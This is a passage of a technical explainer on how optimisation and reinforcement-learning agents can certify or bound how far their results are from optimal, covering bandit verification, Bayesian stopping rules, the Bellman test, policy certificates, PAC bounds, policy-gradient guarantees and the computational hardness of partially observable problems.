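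As an exception, an agent that knows the reward's steepest slope exactly can sometimes verify that it has reached the maximum. Suppose the space is a ball of radius 1 and the reward is $L$ times the distance from the centre. A sample at the centre earns 0, so no point in the ball can earn more than $L$. A sample anywhere on the edge earns $L$, so two samples are enough. Bachoc and colleagues regard this case as mainly of theoretical interest, since one can hardly know a function's exact steepest slope without knowing the function.

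Bachoc and colleagues' practical method is a form of branch and bound. It computes an upper bound on the reward in each part of the space from the reward at the part's centre, the part's size and $L$, and always splits the part with the highest bound. They mention a nuclear engineering problem in which a higher value means a greater hazard, and a safety authority may need proof that no configuration is much worse than the worst one found.

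### Many options and noisy rewards

The same distinction arises when the agent has a finite list of options but the rewards are noisy. In a *multi-armed bandit* problem, each of $n$ options, called arms, gives a random reward with an unknown average. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, 2019) studies how many samples an agent needs to find an arm whose average is within $\epsilon$ of the best.

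If the result has to be *verifiable*, the agent must stop at some point and declare that it has found a good enough arm, and it must be right with high probability whatever the arms are like. It therefore has to try every arm at least once, since an untried arm may be far better than the rest. If the result can be *unverifiable*, the agent names its current favourite after every sample, and it succeeds once its favourites are good enough and stay that way, even if it doesn't know when that happens.

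Suppose $m$ of the $n$ arms are good enough. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson show that the number of samples needed to find a good arm grows with $n$ if the agent must verify the result, but only with $n/m$ if it need not. With 10,000 arms, of which 100 are good, a random selection of 100 arms contains a good one about 63% of the time. The agent can concentrate on such a selection and enlarge it gradually, but it has to try all 10,000 arms to verify the result.

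Katz-Samuels and Jamieson tested this in a simulation based on a *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest with 9,061 captions. Readers had rated each caption funny or not funny, with an average of 155 votes per caption, and the reward was 1 for a funny vote and 0 otherwise. For a wide range of $\epsilon$, the algorithm designed for unverifiable results settled on good captions several orders of magnitude faster than LUCB, a well-known algorithm that can verify its results. LUCB needed several million samples to certify that its caption was within about 0.32 of the best. Even then, an agent relying on the certificate could not rule out that another caption's share of funny votes was about 32 percentage points higher.

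Verification takes far fewer samples if the agent has a fixed target. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson also consider an agent that looks for arms whose average reward is above a given threshold and must, with high probability, never name one below it. Here too, the number of samples it needs to find one grows only with $n/m$, where $m$ is now the number of arms above the threshold. This is the statistical version of a goal test. The agent only has to compare the arm with a number it already knows, so the arms it hasn't tried don't matter.

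*Revisiting Simple Regret* (Zhao, Stephens and colleagues, 2023) improves the unverifiable guarantees by analysing a method called sequential halving. The agent samples all its remaining arms equally often, discards the half with the lower averages, and repeats until one arm is left. The paper proves that, once the budget is large enough, the probability that this arm's expected reward is more than $\epsilon$ below the best arm's falls exponentially as the budget grows. It also gives a variant that works when there are fewer samples than arms, where existing verifiable methods guarantee nothing.

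However, how fast this probability falls depends on the differences between the arms' true averages, which the agent doesn't know. *Bandits with many optimal arms* (de Heide, Cheshire and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar result for a possibly infinite supply of arms. Its method for finding a best arm doesn't need to know what share of the arms is optimal, but the bound on the method's error depends on that share. Although we can prove in both cases that the agent is likely to do well, the agent can't use the proof to work out how well it has done.

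### What 1,000 random draws establish

An agent that knows nothing about its reward function can still learn how its best result ranks among all possible choices. Suppose it draws 1,000 choices uniformly at random and keeps the best. The chance that all 1,000 draws miss the top share $a$ of choices is $(1-a)^{1000}$, which is 5% when $a$ is about 0.3%. So the agent can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of choices beat its best draw.

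In general, Baritompa and Stephens give the number of draws needed to reach the top share $a$ with probability $p$ as

$$N = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-a)}.$$

This number does not depend on the number of variables or on how jagged the reward is. A narrow hidden peak does not invalidate the statement, because it takes up very little of the space. Baritompa and Stephens conjecture that no method can use fewer draws unless it has global information.

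But the agent learns nothing about how much better the remaining 0.3% may be. Suppose it wants a short tour through 24,978 places scattered evenly over a square. The best of 1,000 random tours probably beats 99.7% of all tours, yet it is more than 100 times as long as the shortest one, because nearly all tours zigzag across the square.

A region that takes up a small share of the space can still be wide in every variable. With ten variables between 0 and 1, a cube that covers more than half the range of each can take up only 0.3% of the space, so the agent could miss a peak that broad.

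Statisticians have also tried to estimate the maximum from the distribution of the sampled rewards. If many sampled rewards lie between 90 and 99 and become steadily rarer towards 100, then 100 is a plausible estimate. Solis and Wets describe an early method that fits a polynomial to the distribution, but the distribution does not always have that shape. Another group found a description that fits well under certain conditions, but it requires enough samples close to the optimum. An agent stuck on the wrong peak does not have those samples and cannot tell that they are missing.

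### Bayesian stopping rules

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to there being a hidden peak. It starts with a *prior*, which describes how likely it considers each possible reward function, and updates this after every sample. It can stop sampling once the probability of a significant improvement is low enough.

Suppose the agent gives an even chance to the possibility that nothing beats its current best. If something does, it considers every share $q$ of better choices equally likely. After $n$ random draws that bring no improvement, the probability that it has reached the maximum is

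$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 (1-q)^n\,dq} = \frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

After 98 draws this probability is 99%. If the agent had started with only a 1% chance of having the maximum, the same 98 draws would bring it to 50%. If it had started with an even chance but expected any better choices to make up only a millionth of the space, 98 failures would leave it at almost exactly 50%, because it would have expected to fail whether or not better choices existed. All three agents have seen the same evidence, so their conclusions differ only because of their priors.

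Other rules count peaks. Suppose the agent repeatedly climbs from a random starting point to a nearby peak. As Törn, in *Global Optimization*, points out, it can succeed only if at least one starting point lies in the region from which a climb leads to the global optimum. Without a lower bound on the size of that region, there is no hope of a proper stopping condition. A Bayesian rule replaces the lower bound with a prior. One common version treats every number of peaks, and every division of the space among them, as equally likely beforehand. If $n$ climbs have ended at $w$ different peaks, the expected share of the space that leads to undiscovered peaks is

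$$\frac{w(w+1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

An agent that has found five peaks in 100 climbs therefore expects only 0.3% of starting points to lead to a new one. Bolton (2000) found that a Bayesian stopping criterion worked well with several such algorithms on standard test functions. This is good evidence that the criterion works on functions like those tested, but an agent facing a new reward function has to assume that it is similar to them.

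*Bayesian optimisation* can also estimate how much improvement remains. The agent usually models the reward as a *Gaussian process*, a random function in which nearby choices tend to earn similar rewards. Given the samples, the model supplies a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for every untried choice. Recent stopping rules use these to bound the gap. The agent picks a number $\beta$ large enough that, according to the model, the reward very probably stays below $\mu(x) + \beta\sigma(x)$ for all choices at once. If it can measure rewards exactly and its best so far is $R$, its gap is then very probably at most

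$$\max_x\,[\mu(x) + \beta\sigma(x)] - R,$$

and it stops when this falls below a chosen tolerance. When the agent is tuning the settings of a machine-learning system, for example, it might stop once the bound is smaller than the error in measuring the system's performance.

To calculate this bound, the agent has to find the maximum of $\mu(x) + \beta\sigma(x)$, which may itself have many peaks. The agent knows the formula for this function and can evaluate it with little computation, but finding the maximum can still be hard when there are many variables.

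The bound also depends on how quickly the reward tends to vary under the model. Suppose the agent uses a common type of Gaussian process with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before any samples. It then samples $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and earns 0 both times. If the model's length scale, the distance over which rewards stay similar, is 1, the standard deviation halfway between the samples is 0.17. With $\beta = 2$, the reward there should be below 0.35. If the length scale is 0.1, the standard deviation there is still almost exactly 1, and the reward could be as high as 2.

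The agent usually estimates the length scale from the samples, so it runs the same risk as an agent that estimates $L$ from the slopes it has seen. The probability attached to the bound is an average over possible reward functions, weighted by how likely each is under the model. If the environment produces rewards according to the model, the agent will seldom stop too early. But a model fitted to the rewards 5, 13 and 32 may give almost no weight to a function like $g$, which peaks at 1,000. If $g$ is the true reward, the agent may stop at 32.

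## When can a reinforcement learning agent test whether its policy is optimal?

If a reinforcement learning agent can list all states and actions and knows every reward and transition probability, it can check with a short calculation whether any other policy has a higher expected return. An agent that has to learn the rewards and probabilities by trial can establish with high probability that its policy is within some margin of optimal, but only after a lot of exploration.

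### The Bellman test

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model in which the current state is all that matters for the future. For each state $s$ and action $a$ it specifies a reward $r(s,a)$ and the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of ending up in each state $s'$. Here the MDP is finite, so there are finitely many states and actions. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$. If the agent takes action $a$ once and then goes back to following $\pi$, its expected return is

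$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

The *one-step improvement* from $a$ is $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. A policy is optimal from every state exactly when no action in any state has a positive one-step improvement, or in other words when

$$V^\pi(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s') \Big] \quad \text{for every } s.$$

An agent can use the *Bellman optimality equation* to test whether its policy is optimal. The agent finds $V^\pi$ by solving one linear equation per state, and then compares the actions in each state.

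With 250 states and four actions, an agent has $4^{250}$, or about $3 \times 10^{150}$, policies that pick a fixed action in each state. The test involves only 750 changes, three for each state, because any policy in an MDP that can be improved can be improved by changing its action in a single state. In the clique problems, an agent sometimes had to raise three variables together before it gained anything.

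To see why, suppose that no one-step improvement is larger than $\delta$, and compare $\pi$ with any other policy. An agent that follows the other policy for one step and then returns to $\pi$ gains at most $\delta$. If it follows the other policy for a second step, it gains at most another $\delta$, which counts for only $\gamma\delta$ because it comes one step later. However long it continues, it gains at most

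$$\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $\delta$ is 0, no other policy is better. If some action in a state has a positive one-step improvement, the agent can switch to always taking that action there. This raises the return from that state by at least the improvement and never lowers the return from any other state.

Ju and Lan (2024), in *Strongly-polynomial time and validation analysis of policy gradient methods*, combine the two directions. Writing $g(s)$ for the largest one-step improvement in state $s$, and $V^*(s)$ for the highest expected return from $s$, they show that

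$$g(s) \;\le\; V^*(s) - V^\pi(s) \;\le\; \frac{\max_{s'} g(s')}{1-\gamma}.$$

The agent can therefore bound its optimality gap from both sides without finding the best policy. Linear programming duality also gives the bound, because solving an MDP can be written as a linear program. The bound is looser for an agent that gives more weight to future rewards, because the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99.

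### A two-state example

Suppose an agent in state A can stay there and receive a reward of 1 per step, or move to state B. The move gives a reward of 0, and every later step in B gives a reward of 1.2. The discount factor is 0.9.

An agent that always stays has an expected return of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Being in B is worth $1.2/(1-0.9) = 12$, so moving is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 12 = 10.8$. The one-step improvement is 0.8, so the optimality gap of staying must be between 0.8 and 8, and the true gap is 0.8.

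The upper bound is ten times too high here because it allows for a gain of 0.8 at every step, while the agent can make the move only once. Suppose A had a third action, which pays 1.8 and leaves the agent in A. Its one-step improvement would also be 0.8, since $1.8 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10.8$. The agent could repeat this action forever and earn 18, so the gap would be the full 8.

In the original example, the agent can switch to moving and run the test again. Staying for one step and then moving is now worth $1 + 0.9 \times 10.8 = 10.72$, which is less than 10.8. No change improves the policy, so the agent has proved that moving is optimal.

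This procedure of switching to better actions until none remain is called *policy iteration*. Ju and Lan cite a proof by Yinyu Ye that, for a fixed discount factor, policy iteration needs a number of arithmetic operations that is polynomial in the number of states and actions. They prove a similar result for a method that changes action probabilities gradually. With 250 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, their formula guarantees an exactly optimal policy after about a million updates.

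### A state the agent has not visited

Suppose the agent has only ever stayed in A. It knows that the move itself gives a reward of 0 and that no reward is above 2, but it doesn't know the reward in B. If B gives 2 per step, moving is worth $0.9 \times 20 = 18$, so the gap could be as large as 8. (This equals the earlier bound only by coincidence.) Staying for another million steps would not lower this figure, because the agent learns nothing about B while in A.

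The agent could rule out an improvement without visiting B if it had a tighter limit on the rewards. If it knew that no reward was above 1.1, moving could be worth at most $0.9 \times 11 = 9.9$, and staying would be optimal. With a limit of 2, the agent has to go to B to find out whether moving is better. The limit serves the same purpose as the Lipschitz constant did for an agent sampling a function.

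*Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a textbook section, describes a learner that at first knows only which states and actions exist, not what the actions do or which rewards they bring. One example is a game on a five-by-five grid with monsters, prizes and a repair station. The agent has four actions and 250 states, which combine its position, whether it is damaged and where a prize is. Visiting the repair station seems useless until the agent has learned that being damaged is bad. A hand-written controller can earn about 500 points per 1,000 steps, which gives the agent a score to beat but not an upper bound.

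According to the textbook, an agent that doesn't explore may never discover that a far better policy exists. Comparing the agent with others may not reveal this either. Ju and Lan write that researchers typically judge a trained policy against competing algorithms, a threshold set in advance or a human baseline, none of which provides a certificate of optimality.

### Turning data into a certificate

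Data from B can give a tighter limit than 2. Suppose B's rewards vary at random between 0 and 2, and the agent earns an average of 1.2 over 100 steps there. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, the agent can be 95% confident that B's true average is between 0.93 and 1.47. Moving is then worth between 8.4 and 13.2, so an agent that stays in A has a gap of at most 3.2.

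With more states, the agent has to do this for all unknown rewards and transition probabilities at once. It keeps a *confidence set* of every MDP reasonably consistent with its data, which with high probability includes the true one. The highest return that any policy achieves in any of these MDPs is an upper bound on the true maximum. This is another relaxation, since it lets the agent choose the MDP as well as the policy. The lowest return of the agent's current policy in any of these MDPs is a lower bound on that policy's true return. The current policy therefore falls short of the true maximum by at most the difference between the two bounds.

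In *Policy Certificates*, Dann, Li and colleagues (2019) propose that learning algorithms report such bounds before every episode. A *policy certificate* gives a range for the expected return in the next episode and a limit on how far the policy is from optimal. The probability that every certificate issued during learning is correct must be at least a chosen level, such as 95%. Many algorithms already compute the upper bound because they explore by choosing the policy with the highest expected return in the most favourable plausible MDP. Adding the lower bound takes little extra computation.

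An algorithm could satisfy the requirement trivially by always reporting the largest possible gap. Dann and colleagues therefore also limit either the sum of the certificates or the number of episodes in which a certificate may exceed a given size. To stay within either limit, the algorithm must improve both its policy and its assessment of how good that policy is.

Older guarantees are less informative about any particular episode. A *regret bound* limits the sum of the gaps over many episodes. If the gaps in 10,000 episodes add up to at most 500, the average is at most 0.05, but some episodes may have had a gap of 10, and the bound can't show which ones. Other guarantees limit the number of bad episodes but don't show when they occur. A certificate lets someone intervene in time. In an example from Dann and colleagues, a medical treatment algorithm may have a good policy for common types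 of patients but little experience with an unusual one. A human expert can take over if the certificate for that patient is too weak.

The certificate covers the expected return. An individual patient may still do badly under the best policy.

### How many episodes does it take?

An algorithm is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) if, after a stated number of episodes, it outputs a policy whose gap is at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys how large that number has to be. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, it is about

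$$\frac{SAH^3}{\epsilon^2},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, which include the dependence on $\delta$. Here the rewards and transition probabilities may be different at each step of an episode. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can manage with substantially fewer episodes in the worst case, even with unlimited computing power.

The highest conceivable return in an episode is $H$. To get within 1% of that figure, the formula gives:

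| Problem | States | Actions | Steps per episode | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small maze | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 million |
| A game the size of the monster game | 250 | 4 | 100 | 1 billion |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 10,000 | 2 | 100 | 20 billion |

The required number of episodes is proportional to the number of states, although the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. What the agent learns about an action in one state helps it evaluate every policy that uses that action in that state. But the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. The pole-balancing problem, which Steier uses as an example, has four continuous variables, and dividing each into ten ranges gives 10,000 states. Steier suggests describing the values with a few features instead. The required number of episodes then depends on the number of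 features, but the guarantee assumes that the true values have the chosen form.

If the rewards and transition probabilities are the same at every step, the agent can combine its data from different steps. For this case, Dann and colleagues' algorithm needs about

$$\frac{SAH^2}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{S^2AH^3}{\epsilon}$$

episodes, again without constants and logarithms. An earlier algorithm had $H^4$ in the first term. Part of the improvement came from the certificates themselves, which the new algorithm uses to guide its exploration. For the small maze, the two terms are 400,000 and 4 million, and the first becomes the larger only when the agent wants an accuracy better than 0.01.

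An easy problem may take far fewer episodes. In *best-policy identification*, the agent collects data until it can tell which actions are best, so the number of samples depends on how much worse the other actions are. In the two-state example, moving beats staying if B's average reward is above 10/9, or about 1.111. If the agent's samples from B average 1.2, it needs about 930 of them to conclude with 95% confidence that moving is better. If they average 1.12, the margin is a tenth as large and it needs about 93,000. If B's true average is exactly 10/9, both policies are optimal and no amount of data will show that one is better, but the agent can still prove that its policy is very close to optimal.

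Steier reports that the general rates also depend on the inverse squares of these margins, and on how easily the agent can reach each state. A state that no policy reaches more than once in 1,000 episodes can contribute at most 0.1 to the gap when an episode's return is at most 100, so the agent may not need to know what to do there. The agent does not know the margins in advance, so it cannot predict how long it will need, but it can tell from its confidence intervals when it has finished. Steier recommends deploying a policy only once its certificate is below the required tolerance.

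### When policy gradients reach the global maximum

Instead of using the Bellman test or confidence sets, many learning agents adjust their action probabilities in the direction that increases the expected return fastest, a method called *policy gradient*. These agents can stop improving at a policy that is not optimal, because the expected return is not a concave function of the probabilities.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 if it goes through two doors in a row, and 0 otherwise. It goes through the first with probability $p$ and, if it gets that far, through the second with probability $q$. Ignoring discounting, its expected return is $pq$. An agent that always turns back has $p = q = 0$. Raising either probability alone leaves the return at 0, so the gradient is zero at this point, although the maximum return is 1.

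The Bellman test detects the problem because an agent standing in front of the second door would gain 1 by going through it. The slope does not reveal this because it weights the improvement in each state by how often the current policy visits that state, and this policy never reaches the second door. If half the episodes started there instead, raising $q$ would increase the expected reward, and once $q$ had risen, raising $p$ would too.

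Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove a general version of this. Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability that a training episode starts in state $s$, and $d^*(s)$ the discounted share of time that an optimal policy spends there. Let $D$ be the largest ratio $d^*(s)/\mu(s)$ over all states. Finally, let $G$ be the most that the agent could gain in training by switching to another policy if the slope stayed the same all the way. Then

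$$V^* - V^\pi \;\le\; \frac{D\,G}{1-\gamma}.$$

Mathematicians call this kind of inequality *gradient domination*. If $D$ is finite and no allowed direction increases the return, $G$ is 0 and the policy is globally optimal, even though the return is not concave. The agent doesn't know $d^*$, but it can still bound the ratio by starting its training episodes in all states equally often. The ratio is then at most the number of states, as *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes.

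In the two-state example, suppose every episode starts in A and the agent always stays. The slope with respect to the probability of moving is 8, so $G$ is 8, although the agent would gain only 0.8. Like the Bellman bound, the slope overestimates the gain because it is calculated as if the agent could repeat the improvement at every step.

If the states where episodes start aren't varied enough, a tiny slope is no evidence that the policy is good. Agarwal and colleagues construct a chain of states with a reward only at the far end. Suppose the chain has 1,002 states, every episode starts at the near end, and the agent chooses the right action with a probability below 1/4 in each state. Then the slope is less than $10^{-119}$, but the gap is at least 125. The discount factor is 1000/1001, so by Ju and Lan's inequality some state has a one-step improvement of at least 0.12. An agent that knew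 the MDP would find this improvement with the Bellman test.

Even among policy gradient methods that are sure to reach the maximum, the number of updates needed to guarantee a small gap can vary enormously. Suppose there are two states, two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a target gap of 0.1. If the agent changes its action probabilities directly and starts equally often in both states, Agarwal and colleagues' formula guarantees success after about 92 billion updates. The *natural policy gradient*, which rescales each update so that it no longer matters how often the agent visits a state, needs at most 2,000, and this number does not grow with the number of states or actions. These are worst-case guarantees, so the agent may reach the target much sooner. But it can stop after 2,000 exact natural policy gradient updates with a suitable step size, because its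 gap is then guaranteed to be at most 0.1.

An agent that uses the common *softmax* policy has no such count. It gives each action a score and chooses each with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Agarwal and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient updates of the scores converge to an optimal policy if every state is a possible starting point and the steps are small enough, but they give no limit on how long this takes and suspect that it can be exponentially slow. When the agent rarely chooses an action, the slope for its score is small however good the action is. In the two-state example, if the agent moves with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the slope for that action's score is only about 0.0008, but the gap is still almost 0.8. Adding a penalty that keeps the probabilities away from zero gives a definite time limit.

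These results assume that the agent can compute the slope exactly. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) proves that an agent with a separate probability for each action in each state can still converge to the global maximum even if its updates are biased by weighting the states wrongly. Ju and Lan show how an agent that estimates action values from samples can also estimate the largest one-step improvements, and so obtain an approximate bound on its gap. It needs about four times as many samples to halve the error of these estimates.

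The bound the agent gets while learning applies to the average gap of all the policies it has used so far. To assess its final policy, the agent has to collect new data with that policy. It also needs estimates for every action in every state, so an agent that has never visited B still can't run the test.

### What the guarantees assume

Each guarantee requires the agent to have particular information:

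| Guarantee | What the agent needs | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman test | All rewards and transition probabilities | Whether its policy is optimal, and a bound on the gap if it is not |
| Policy certificate | A limit on the rewards, and data on the relevant states and actions | A bound on the gap in the next episode, with high probability |
| PAC guarantee | The number of states and actions, the length of an episode and a limit on the rewards | That its gap is at most $\epsilon$ after a set number of episodes, with high probability |
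| Gradient domination | Exact slopes, a separate probability for each action in each state, and training that starts in all states that matter | A bound on the gap from the slope |

All four tests also require that the agent can tell which state it is in and that the environment's rules do not change. If the agent sees only part of the state, it may have to use the same action probabilities in two situations that call for different actions. The tests do not apply in this form in that case, or when a neural network has to represent a policy for more states than anyone can list.

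The discount factor must be below 1 or the episodes must have a fixed length, since otherwise a small improvement repeated forever could add up to an unlimited gain. The PAC counts also assume that the agent starts afresh in each episode. If B were a trap, an agent that explored it would lose one episode, but without restarts it could never return to A.

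## What takes the optimality test away in realistic environments?

The Bellman test assumes that the agent can change its action in one state and behave as before everywhere else. An agent that cannot tell two states apart cannot change its action in one without also changing it in the other.

### Blind controllers

A *blind controller* is a policy that ignores everything the agent could observe or remember. At every step, the agent draws its action from the same fixed probability distribution. A sprinkler that comes on with the same probability every hour, whatever the weather, follows such a policy.

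Finding the best blind controller can be NP-hard even if the agent acts only twice. Take a graph with adjacency matrix $A$ and one action for each point. The first action, $i$, takes the agent to state $i$ and pays nothing. The second action, $j$, pays $A_{ij}$, which is 1 if points $i$ and $j$ are joined and 0 otherwise. With the distribution $x$, the agent chooses $i$ and then $j$ with probability $x_i x_j$, so its expected reward is

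$$\sum_{i,j} x_i A_{ij} x_j = x^\top A x.$$

This is the quadratic in the Motzkin–Straus theorem. The best blind controller therefore earns $1 - 1/w$, where $w$ is the size of the largest clique, so anyone who knows this reward can calculate $w$. The problem is trivial for an agent that sees its state, because it can go to any point that has a neighbour, choose that neighbour and earn 1.

In the five-point graph with a triangle and a separate pair, the best blind controller puts probability 1/3 on each point of the triangle and gets an expected reward of 2/3. In state 1, action 2 would give a reward of 1, so the Bellman test shows an improvement of 1/3. The agent can't use this improvement, because if it always chose action 2, it would also choose it at the first step, land in state 2 and get no reward. In any graph with at least one link, the test shows an improvement for every blind controller,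 including the best one.

A clock would be enough for the agent to escape this problem, even if it still couldn't see its state. It could then use a different rule for each step, choosing action 1 and then action 2 to earn a reward of 1. The environment is very simple, so the difficulty comes from the limits on the agent's policy.

Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, proved NP-hardness for the more usual kind of process, which never ends and has a discount factor $\gamma$. In their construction, action $a$ leads to state $a$ from everywhere, so the state is always the agent's previous action. They start from a graph in which every point has exactly three links, and the agent pays $1/\gamma$ whenever its new action is the same as its previous one or joined to it. With $n$ points and a random starting state,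 the discounted average cost of the controller $x$ is

$$\frac{4(1-\gamma)}{n\gamma} + x^\top (A + I)\,x,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term is the same for every controller. By a mirror-image version of the Motzkin–Straus theorem, the lowest value of the second is $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the size of the largest set of points with no two joined. On the corners of a cube, for example, the agent can pick four corners that share no edge and use each with probability 1/4. It then pays only when it repeats itself, and the second term is 1/4.

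Even a good blind controller may be hard to certify. In another construction by Vlassis and colleagues, the agent pays $c_i$ per step in state $i$ until it happens to choose action $i$. The best probabilities then involve square roots. With two states, costs of 2 and 3 and a discount factor of 8/9, the agent should choose the first action with probability $(10\sqrt{6} - 21)/8$, or about 0.437. Deciding whether some controller meets a target cost requires deciding whether a sum of square roots is at most a given whole number, and nobody has proved that this question belongs to NP. Quadratic programs, by contrast, always have a best solution whose fractions are short enough for it to serve as a certificate.

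The problem is easy when every action is as likely to take the agent from one state to another as to take it back, and the reward in each state is proportional to the probability of starting there. The return is then a convex function of the action probabilities, so at least one best controller always takes the same action. The agent can try each action in turn and keep the one with the highest return.

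### Agents that see the state but cannot use it freely

An agent that sees its state perfectly can still face the same problem if its policy has to come from a restricted class. In *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in Markov Decision Processes*, Banijamali, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2018) consider an agent with a few ready-made policies, perhaps from an expert. At every step, the agent picks one of these policies at random, with fixed probabilities, and follows it. In a queue, it might mix a policy that serves customers slowly and cheaply with one that serves them fast.

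Finding the best mixing probabilities $w$ is NP-hard, and the proof is similar to the two-step argument. In the first step, the agent moves to state $i$ with probability $w_i$. It then draws a policy, and moves to a costly state if that policy is $i$ again or is joined to $i$ in a graph with adjacency matrix $A$. The expected cost is proportional to $w^\top(A + I)w$. Banijamali and colleagues call the result somewhat surprising, because an agent with no restrictions on its policy could find the best one in polynomial time. In that case some best policy is deterministic, whereas the best mixture may have to be random.

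Banijamali and colleagues add that even approximating the best mixture is hard when the error is measured as a ratio of costs. A cost of 0.01 is ten times a cost of 0.001, but the difference is tiny if costs can go up to 1. In this construction, Bomze and de Klerk's method for quadratics can still get the agent within 1% of the full range of costs in polynomial time. Banijamali and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that does almost as well as the best mixture when the ready-made policies tend to visit the same states.

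A neural network that chooses actions in millions of states with one set of weights is a restricted policy too. If the agent adjusts a weight to improve its action in one state, its actions in other states may change, so it can no longer assume that it can make each improvement separately. The two proofs don't show that any particular network is hard to optimise, however.

### Partial observation with memory

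A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation at each step instead of the state. The observation depends on the state, perhaps randomly, and several states may produce the same one. For example, a robot in a hotel corridor sees a door but can't tell which floor it is on. The agent may remember everything it has seen and done, which can help it infer the state.

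In principle, this agent can restore the Bellman test by treating its whole history as the state. But with two actions and two possible observations, there are about $10^{18}$ histories of 30 steps. Delayed observations also increase the number of states to track. If an agent with 250 states and four actions sees each state ten steps late, it has to track the last state it saw and its ten actions since, which gives 262 million combinations. According to *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025), planning with a constant delay is NP-hard in general, although fast methods exist for environments with little or no randomness.

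The class *PSPACE* contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, because an algorithm can try every possible certificate and reuse the same memory each time. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves that finding the best policy in a POMDP with a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is larger than NP. If so, even the claim that some policy earns at least $t$ does not always have a short certificate, whereas an agent with a good clique or tour could at least prove how good it was by presenting it.

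How hard the problem is depends on what the policy may use:

| What the policy may use | Deciding whether some policy reaches a given return |
|---|---|
| The current state | In P |
| Nothing, with the same action throughout | In P |
| Nothing, with random choices | NP-hard |
| The latest observation, with one action for each | NP-complete |
| The whole history, for a fixed number of steps | PSPACE-complete |
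| The whole history, with no last step | Undecidable |

The agent may not even be able to calculate its own policy's expected total reward. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, this calculation is PP-complete for policies with short descriptions, where PP is a class that lies between NP and PSPACE. The agent can still get a good estimate, but not the exact value, by averaging the total reward over many runs.

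*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves the result in the last row. The first case is an agent that needs a plan whose probability of success exceeds a given threshold. Its environment has finitely many states, but the agent has only probabilistic information about which one it is in, and there is no limit on the plan's length. No algorithm can decide in every case whether such a plan exists. The same holds for POMDPs without a last step, whether the agent maximises its discounted, total or average reward.

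With discounting, an agent that has enough time can still bound its optimality gap. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, everything after the first 88 steps is worth less than 0.001 in total. The agent could compare all policies over those 88 steps and get within 0.001 of the maximum. But no algorithm can always decide whether some policy earns more than an exact figure, such as 7. Madani and colleagues found that without discounting, even approximating the maximum is undecidable.

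A team of agents that share a reward but not their observations faces an even harder problem. With a limited number of steps, this problem is complete for NEXP, which is provably larger than P, so this is one of the few cases in which hardness does not depend on an unproved assumption.

All these results concern the worst case, where observations may carry almost no information about the state. The problem gets easier for the agent if observations always carry a fair amount of information. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) mentions recent learning algorithms for such "observable" POMDPs that run in quasi-polynomial time.

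### Few samples, too much computation

Steier suggests that an agent that sees its state but has too many states to list can use features, which are $d$ numbers it computes for each state. If the best expected return from any state, and for each action there, is a weighted sum of these numbers, a number of samples polynomial in $d$ is enough to determine a good policy.

Kane, Lovett and colleagues proved in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the agent may still be unable to compute that policy. Unless NP equals RP, no randomised algorithm can always find a policy within 1/4 of the best in polynomial time, even if rewards lie between 0 and 1, transitions are deterministic and there are only two actions. *RP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast randomised algorithm never answers yes when the answer is no, and answers yes with reasonable probability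 when the answer is yes. Few researchers expect it to equal NP.

The proof starts from *3-SAT*, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies a logical formula. The formula consists of clauses such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_5$", and an assignment has to make at least one part of every clause true. Each state of the MDP contains an assignment, and the agent's three actions each flip one variable in the first clause that the assignment doesn't satisfy. Suppose exactly one assignment, $w^*$, satisfies the formula. At least one of the three variables must differ from its value in $w^*$, so some action always brings the agent one flip closer, but the agent doesn't know which one.

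*Computational Complexity*, a chapter of lecture notes, uses a simpler version to explain where the features come from. Each flip costs 1, so the best return from an assignment $w$ is minus the number $D$ of variables in which it differs from $w^*$. If we write true as 1 and false as −1, then for $v$ variables

$$D = \frac{v - (w_1 w_1^* + \dots + w_v w_v^*)}{2}.$$

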